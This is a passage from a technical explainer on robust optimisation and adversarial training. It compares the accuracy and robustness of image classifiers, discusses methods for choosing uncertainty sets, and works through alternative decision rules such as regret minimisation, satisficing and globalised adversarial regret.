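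There is good evidence that more data help on real images. RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Extra photographs raised ordinary accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows ordinary accuracy rising from 60.86% to 69.15% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%.

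Generated images have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and images generated by a diffusion model. With photographs alone, its ordinary accuracy was 77.2% and its accuracy after a 40-step search was 56.9%. With equal shares of photographs and generated images, these rose to 93.3% and 71.3%.

More data can also help ordinary training, however, so these gains do not necessarily reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy by the same amount. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on small samples sometimes raised ordinary accuracy, especially for handwritten digits, because it acted like regularisation. As the training set grew, this advantage disappeared and adversarial training began to lower ordinary accuracy. A shortage of data probably explains a large part of the loss on benchmarks, but it cannot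 explain the loss in their constructed task, which remains with any amount of data.

### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran proposed that the cost comes from using models that are too simple. In the account given by Morris and colleagues, Nakkiran constructed a classification problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{ordinary error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive $\gamma$. A linear classifier with almost no ordinary error is therefore wrong on almost every attacked input, though a more complicated classifier may avoid this.

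Suppose half of all patients are healthy and have a first reading of 1. The rest are diabetic, half with a first reading of 0 and half with a first reading of 2. The second reading is 0.1 for diabetic patients and $-0.1$ for healthy ones. An attacker can change each reading by 0.3.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if the second reading is above 0 | 100% | 0% |
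| Flag if the first reading is above 1.5 | 75% | 75% |
| Flag if the first reading is below 0.5 or above 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

The first two rules are linear, and no linear rule has a robust accuracy above 75%. The third rule needs two thresholds, but it removes the conflict completely.

Larger networks tend to be more accurate on both ordinary and attacked inputs. RobustBench includes two CIFAR-100 networks trained by the same method with 50 million generated images. The smaller network scores 72.58% on ordinary images and 38.77% under attack, and the larger one scores 75.22% and 42.66%. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks could not fit their adversarial training data. But in some tasks larger networks must still give up ordinary accuracy to become robust, because the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, however complicated.

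### How far the boundary moves

Morris and colleagues studied how much adversarial training changes a classifier that can draw any boundary. They compared the boundary with the lowest adversarial error to the one with the lowest ordinary error. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two is at most a constant times the radius $\rho$ if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt\rho$ if it may have corners.

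A rough calculation in two dimensions gives both rates. Under attack, a classifier also misclassifies patients it normally gets right if they lie within $\rho$ of its boundary. The adversarial error is therefore roughly the ordinary error plus an amount proportional to $\rho$ times the boundary's length, so adversarial training favours shorter boundaries.

- At a corner, cutting across at depth $m$ shortens the boundary by about $m$, which saves about $\rho m$. The cut misclassifies an area of about $m^2$. The densities of the two classes are equal on the ordinary boundary and grow apart with distance from it, so they differ by about $m$ in that area. The extra ordinary error is about $m^3$, and it balances the saving when $m$ is about $\sqrt\rho$.
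- Along a smooth curve, moving one unit of boundary inwards by $m$ also saves about $\rho m$. The extra ordinary error is about $m^2$, so the balance comes when $m$ is about $\rho$.

The theorem limits how far the boundary moves, which does not by itself determine how much accuracy is lost. In the smooth case of this calculation, moving the boundary by about $\rho$ reduces ordinary accuracy by only about $\rho^2$, but the constants depend on how many patients lie nearby. A boundary that moves by 0.1 may pass hardly any patients or 30% of them. The distance also gives no information about robust accuracy, which can be poor even if the boundary does not move, because many patients may lie within $\rho$ of it.

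The theorem does not contradict the constructed task, because it assumes continuous densities for both classes, and the task's strong feature takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$. But even a similar bound for that task could allow a large loss of accuracy. The best ordinary classifier and the strong-feature classifier disagree mainly about cases whose strong feature is wrong. In a typical positive case of this kind, the weak features average 0.2, and the ordinary classifier's boundary lies where they average about 0.05. Lowering each weak feature by 0.15, well within the attacker's limit of 0.4, moves the case across the boundary. Yet the strong-feature classifier's ordinary accuracy is nearly nine percentage points lower.

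The theorem has limited practical use for image networks. In the smooth case, the constant in the bound grows in proportion to the number of features if other properties of the densities stay fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at a radius of 8/255 the bound is about 96 times a further constant, although no pixel can change by more than 1. For classifiers fitted to a sample, the smooth version needs roughly $\rho^{-2d}$ examples for $d$ features, or $10^{20}$ for ten features and a radius of 0.1. The theorem does show that, under its assumptions, the best robust boundary approaches the best ordinary one as the radius shrinks.

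### A radius that changes the right answer

Robustness also reduces accuracy when the uncertainty set is so large that it contains inputs with a different correct label. No model can then meet the training requirement, as with the earlier pairs of healthy and diabetic patients within $2\rho$ of each other. Tsipras and colleagues note that training would fail at the radii they used to visibly change images into another class, such as 0.125 per pixel on CIFAR-10.

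That is about four times the usual limit of 8/255. At smaller radii they measured these results for one network design, whose accuracy after ordinary training was 92.2%:

| Training and test radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The loss of ordinary accuracy rises from 2.6 to 12.6 percentage points as the radius grows. A change of 2/255 is hardly visible and should not make a cat look like a dog, so changed labels probably don't explain the loss at that radius. Most of the 12.6-point loss probably came from the training methods, data and networks of 2018 rather than from the radius, since the network discussed above has 95.76% ordinary accuracy at 8/255.

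Outside image recognition, it can be unclear whether an attack has changed the true label. Changing a patient's recorded glucose, for example, does not change whether the patient has diabetes. But if the altered readings are typical of healthy patients, even an ideal doctor who saw only those readings would give the wrong diagnosis. The attack has then removed the evidence for the true label without changing the label itself, so the loss of accuracy fits the first explanation, in which the most accurate and the most robust classifiers differ.

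### Methods that claim a lower cost

Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already be wrong about the original input, or it may be right about the input but wrong somewhere within the radius. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

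$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term penalises the network when its output on the altered input differs from its output on the original, regardless of the true label. $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

The RobustBench figures for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design show what this achieved:

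| Training | Wrong on the original | Right on the original, wrong under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 12.9% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 15.1% | 31.8% | 53.1% |

TRADES raised robust accuracy by nine points but lowered ordinary accuracy by a further 2.2 points, which is a good trade if attacks are common. *Auto-ART* (2026) also cites a later finding that a gradient search can overstate the robustness of TRADES under some settings.

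With enough data, raising $\beta$ may lower ordinary accuracy without improving robustness. Wu and colleagues used TRADES to train vision transformers with 50 million generated images. In one network, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 71.3% to 70.7%.

MixedNUTS, from 2024, combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one without further training. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists its ordinary accuracy as 83.08% and its robust accuracy as 41.80%. MixedNUTS is 7.9 points higher in ordinary accuracy than the highest-ranked single network and 0.9 points lower in robust accuracy, but it has to run two networks for every image. The best vision transformer has nearly the same ordinary accuracy as MixedNUTS, and its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher.

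Some apparent improvements disappear under stronger attacks. MeanSparse, also from 2024, modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing small variations in its internal values. It seemed to raise the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A stronger attack lowered the modified network's robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score.

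Papers from 2026 report smaller advances. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by about five points on the paper's combined measure, with a modest fall in ordinary accuracy. *Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, compared its method with nine others on CIFAR-100 and reported that it had the highest average of ordinary and AutoAttack accuracy.

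Such a mean weights the two accuracies equally, which is appropriate only if half of all inputs come from an attacker. If attackers supply 1% of inputs, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from the start of this section is 93.8% accurate overall, and the robust network of the same design is 92.2% accurate.

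## Choosing the set, and what happens when it is wrong

Robust optimisation appeals to analysts who know too little to specify a probability distribution. But its guarantee covers only cases in the uncertainty set, so analysts still need to know what can happen in order to choose the set. If a hospital trains its classifier for meter errors of up to 0.2, it has no guarantee against an error of 0.3, and nothing in the training problem reveals that the limit was too low.

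One reply is that a range is easier to defend than a full distribution, because an engineer can often vouch for a meter's largest error without knowing how often each error occurs. Another is that data can support the choice of range. A third is that the set does not have to contain the true value. *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* (Wang, Becker and colleagues, 2024) repeats the point, from a 2009 textbook on robust optimisation, that a set containing the true value with high probability is enough to make a constraint hold with high probability, but is often larger than necessary.

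An experiment in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) shows how much larger a set that covers most of the data can be than the sets that perform best. The task was to buy enough of 50 items at the lowest total cost when the costs were uncertain. Kurtz and van Parys simulated 4,000 lists of normally distributed costs and built ellipsoids of different sizes around the average list. The ellipsoids that gave the best compromises between average and worst cost on new data were at most about 12% of the size needed to hold 99% of the training lists, and they contained none of the training or test lists.

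Kurtz and van Parys's conclusion that the robust guarantee is practically useless at such sizes is too harsh for normally distributed costs. They measure size by squared distance from the average, in units of standard deviations. A typical list of 50 costs is at about 50, far outside the small ellipsoids, which reach only to about 9. But the worst-case cost of a plan over an ellipsoid of size 9 is its average cost plus $\sqrt 9 = 3$ standard deviations of its total cost, and the total cost of a plan chosen beforehand stays below that level about 99.9% of the time. This is possible because the 50 costs can deviate in many ways that barely affect the plan's total, which depends on only one combination of them. This defence of the small set assumes that the costs are normally distributed, which is the kind of knowledge robust optimisation was supposed to do without.

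### Measurement tolerances

When the uncertainty comes from an instrument, the analyst can take the set from the instrument's specification. If the maker states that a glucose meter is accurate to within 0.1 and a blood pressure cuff to within 0.05, each reading gets its own range. The analyst must still decide which errors can occur together, because that determines the set's shape. The guarantee then holds for every error within the tolerances, however few patients the hospital has.

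Setting the uncertainty set from a manufacturer's stated tolerance fails when errors come from a source the tolerance doesn't cover. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) lists faulty sensors, records that are out of date by the time someone uses them, and patients' own reports of their habits and medication.

Without a specification, the hospital can compare its meter with a reference device. One of Tanaka and colleagues' rules for sizing a set is to take the smallest one that contains every observed value. Suppose the hospital fixes the set's centre and shape and then makes 19 comparisons. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it has at most a 5% chance of falling outside the set, by the ranking argument behind Bertsimas and Boucher's radius. But one botched comparison can make the set far too large.

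### Cross-validation

Practitioners usually choose a regularisation penalty by cross-validation, and they can choose a radius the same way. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four with each candidate radius, and measure the loss on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been used for testing, then keep the radius with the lowest average loss. This requires no assumption about the size of the errors, but it estimates the loss only on data like the training data and gives no bound on the loss for other data.

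Cross-validation on ordinary accuracy also tunes the radius for that accuracy rather than for protection. In the CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues, ordinary accuracy fell as the radius grew, so this method would select a radius of zero. Validating on attacked images does not solve the problem, because someone first has to choose the radius of the attack.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) distinguishes three radii: the one that cross-validation selects, the one with the lowest test loss, and the smallest one at which the robust training loss is at least as high as the test loss in 95% of trials. Only the third gives any assurance that the robust training loss does not underestimate the test loss.

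Gotoh and colleagues propose plotting the average loss at each radius against the model's sensitivity to a change of population, so that the designer can see how much the average loss rises with each increase in protection. In the earlier example with ten cases, cross-validation would select model A for its slightly lower average loss, but the plot would also show how much more A's losses vary than B's.

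### Confidence regions for the population

A statistician can instead choose the radius of an ambiguity set so that it contains the true distribution with a probability of, say, 95%. For data with $m$ dimensions and $N$ cases, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the standard Wasserstein radius as

$$\rho_N = \left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2 N}\right)^{1/\max(m,\,2)},$$

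provided $N$ is large enough to make this at most 1. Here $\beta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $m$ and on how often the data take extreme values. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true expected loss of the trained model is then no higher than its robust training loss.

The constants are usually unknown, but they cancel when one compares radii for the same kind of data:

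| Dimensions | Radius at 100,000 cases, as a share of the radius at 1,000 | Increase in data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 times |
| 5 | 40% | 32 times |
| 10 | 63% | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 95% | about $10^{30}$ times |

With 100 dimensions, a hundredfold increase in data hardly changes the radius. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent draws from the population on which the hospital will use the model, and that extreme values are very rare. If the population changes, the guarantee no longer holds. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds that such radii can be far too cautious in practice, and that an analyst who picks a smaller one by rule of thumb loses the guarantee.

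Newer results, such as that of Fang and colleagues, allow smaller radii because they bound the loss directly. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the bound is valid if the penalty $\rho\|w\|_*$ is at least as large as the gap between the average training loss and the true average loss. When the readings and the weights both have limited Euclidean length, that gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ however many features there are, and the radius can shrink at the same rate. Wang and colleagues note that, more generally, a limit on how fast the loss can change with the inputs is enough to avoid the problem with dimensions.

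Some reweighting sets cannot be confidence regions. A Kullback–Leibler set, for example, only reweights the recorded cases, so it cannot contain a continuous distribution at any radius, although a bound on the loss can still hold. The choice of 95% is a further weakness. Gotoh and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect this level to be related to good results on new data.

### Conformal sets

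Bertsimas and Boucher's method of setting the radius from past errors is an example of split conformal prediction. The same procedure works with any score, fixed in advance, that measures how badly an outcome disagrees with the model's prediction. The analyst computes the score on calibration cases, which were not used in training, and sets the radius from the ranked scores as before. The next outcome then falls in the set with at least the chosen probability, however poor the model is.

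The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A change of population or an attacker breaks this assumption. The guarantee also covers only a single outcome, so a conformal radius does not certify that a Wasserstein set contains the true distribution.

Calibration determines the set's size but not its shape. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, learn the shape from data. They use sets with flat sides and orient the sides to minimise the worst-case cost of the resulting decision. They then compute the radius on separate data. If they used the same data for both steps, the shape would fit chance features of that sample and the set could be too small.

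The table shows their results for three simulated tasks with a target of 90%, averaged over 20 runs. All the sets contained between 89.8% and 90.2% of new outcomes. Regret is the decision's loss minus the loss of the best decision in hindsight.

| Task | Worst-case cost: box | Ball | Learned set | Regret: box | Ball | Learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost | 0.148 | 0.178 | 0.054 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
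| Linear cost plus a quadratic penalty | 0.224 | 0.236 | 0.137 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Ordering stock | 0.897 | 0.795 | 0.783 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The worst-case cost is the highest cost over each method's own set, so a lower figure means a stronger guarantee at the same level of confidence, but not necessarily lower actual costs. On the first two tasks, the learned set had about twice the regret of the plain box. An analyst should prefer the learned set when a budget must be guaranteed, though the box might do better if average cost matters more.

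Separate calibration made little difference in these tasks, where reusing the data still covered more than 90% of outcomes. Coverage fell short, as it can in theory, in a further test with four uncertain quantities instead of two.

### Sets of the wrong kind or size

A set can have a sensible size and still describe the wrong kind of error. Suppose one classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single strong feature, which averages 1 in the direction of the correct label. Another puts a weight of 0.02 on each of 100 weak features, which each average 0.5 in that direction. Both classifiers have an average score of 1. The table gives the size of error that reduces each classifier's average score to zero.

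| Limit on the error | One strong feature | 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 1 | 5 |
| Largest single change | 1 | 0.5 |

Training against errors of limited length favours the second classifier, which tolerates only half as large a change to every feature as the first does. This is one way to get the sharp drop that *Generalist++* reported when the test uses a different norm from training.

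The same can happen with ambiguity sets, and Gotoh and colleagues warn that a robust solution may be even more fragile than the ordinary one. For example, one model might have five losses of 0.2 and five of 0.8, and another nine losses of 0.45 and one of 1.1. The first has the lower average, 0.50 against 0.515. Under a chi-square set with $\sqrt{2r} = 0.5$, the second has the lower worst-case average, 0.61 against 0.65, because its losses have a smaller standard deviation. But if the population changes so that 10% of the weight moves from the lowest losses to the highest, the second model averages 0.58 and the first 0.56. A designer who chose the second model for its robustness would therefore have a higher average loss both before and after the change.

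In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) provide evidence on sets that are too small. They trained image classifiers that output a list of plausible labels, and calibrated the lists so that 90% would include the true label (90% coverage). They calibrated on attacked images, with pixel changes of 8/255 or 16/255. Coverage fell as the attack on the test images grew stronger, and stayed between 88% and 92% only over a limited range of strengths. Calibrating on a stronger attack raised coverage. Both attacks used a single gradient step, so a longer search would probably have lowered coverage further.

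Sets that are too large also make results worse. In the purchasing experiment, once the ellipsoid exceeded about 17% of the size needed to hold 99% of the training lists, both the average and the worst cost on new data rose as it grew, because the plan was chosen to protect against combinations of costs that never occurred. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) reports a similar pattern for investment portfolios, where results were stable around a calibrated radius and deteriorated when the radius was much larger. A designer can detect an oversized set by testing on ordinary data, but an undersized one may go unnoticed until an error outside the set occurs.

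### Alternatives to the strict worst case

Other decision rules are designed to depend less on one radius or to soften the worst case. Suppose the meter can be in only four states, and the hospital has six models with the following losses.

| Model | Accurate | Reads 0.1 high | Reads 0.2 high | Reads 0.2 low | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | Trust the recorded data |
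| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.42 | Satisficing, acceptable loss 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Strict worst case |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.02 | Minimise regret |
| E | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.40 | Globalised adversarial regret |
| F | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.36 | Protect against 95% of cases |

The strict worst case selects C, whose loss is five times A's if the meter is accurate.

**Regret.** Leonard Savage proposed minimising regret in 1951 as a less cautious alternative to Wald's rule. A model's regret in a state is its loss minus the lowest loss any model achieves there, and Savage's rule is to choose the model whose largest regret is smallest. That model is D, whose largest regret is 0.35, while every other model's is at least 0.38. D has the smallest mainly because it is almost perfect when the meter reads low, which raises the other models' regret in that state. In the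 other three states it does worse than A, the model that ignores uncertainty. In Kurtz and van Parys's example of placing a delivery hub, minimising regret likewise protects less than ignoring the uncertainty, whatever the size of the error. Minimising regret is also NP-hard even for some linear programs.

**Satisficing.** Robust satisficing starts from a loss $c$ that the designer would accept if the recorded data were exact. It then looks for the model whose loss rises most slowly as the data depart from the record:

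$$\min_{\theta,\ \alpha \ge 0}\ \alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, u) \le c + \alpha\,d(u) \ \text{ for all } u,$$

where $d(u)$ is the size of the error. With $c = 0.20$, only A and B qualify. B needs an allowance of 0.25 for each 0.1 of error and A needs 0.30, so the rule selects B.

A hospital may find it easier to name an acceptable loss than a radius. But Kurtz and van Parys prove that if the loss is convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain quantity, and some technical conditions hold, then some satisficing solution is also the strict worst-case solution for some radius. The table shows the same pattern at three values of $c$. B is the worst-case choice when errors cannot exceed 0.1, and changing $c$ to 0.10 or 0.50 selects A or C respectively.

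In linear regression, the worst-case loss at radius $\rho$ is $\|z\| + \rho\|w\|$, where $z$ is the vector of residuals and $w$ the weights. This is at most $c + \alpha\rho$ at every radius exactly when $\|z\| \le c$ and $\|w\| \le \alpha$. Satisficing therefore finds the smallest weights that fit the training data to within $c$, which is regularised regression with the penalty determined by $c$.

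**Most perturbations.** If the state in which the meter reads 0.2 high has a probability of at most 5%, a designer who accepts a 5% risk can ignore it. F then has the lowest worst-case loss, 0.36, but its loss in the ignored state is 0.90. Wang and colleagues use a related rule to learn the size and shape of an uncertainty set. They minimise the average objective over a family of similar problems while requiring the constraints to hold with a chosen probability. They enforce this through the conditional value at risk, which also depends on how badly a constraint fails, so F's 0.90 would count against it. The method did better on new data than earlier robust methods in portfolio and stock-control problems. The probability is averaged over the family, so the constraints may fail more often in any one problem.

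**Globalised adversarial regret.** Kurtz and van Parys propose a rule that does not commit to one radius. For each radius $\rho$, with uncertainty set $U_\rho$, they compare a model's worst-case loss with the lowest worst-case loss that any model could achieve at that radius:

$$A(\theta, \rho) = \max_{u \in U_\rho} L(\theta, u) \;-\; \min_{\theta'} \max_{u \in U_\rho} L(\theta', u).$$

The simplest version minimises the largest value of $A$ over all the radii considered. In the table, the best worst-case losses at radii of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.50. E's are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.62, so it is never more than 0.12 above the best. Every other model is at least 0.20 above the best at some radius. Under this measure, unlike ordinary regret, D's result when the meter reads low does not count in D's favour.

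The designer still has to choose the largest radius, but an overestimate matters less because the model must also do well at small radii. For the linear regression above, the rule only has to balance the excess loss at radius zero against the excess loss at the largest radius. The solution is again a regularised regression, with a radius between those two, so the rule is in effect a principled way to choose the penalty.

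In the purchasing experiment, the new rule gave better combinations of average and worst-case cost than the other methods when costs were normally distributed. Satisficing came close but was sensitive to the cost chosen as acceptable. When items with high average costs had low variance, some versions of the new rule beat the non-robust plan on average cost. With heavy-tailed costs, the results depended on a setting that controls how fast the excess may grow with the radius. The strictest setting nearly matched the lowest worst-case cost, while looser settings had lower average costs but higher worst-case costs than most other methods.

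These tests used simulated costs and a linear problem that takes about six seconds to solve. Applying the rule means computing the best achievable worst-case loss at every candidate radius, and the experiment used 100 radii. For an image network, each radius would require a separate run of adversarial training, which finds only an approximate solution.
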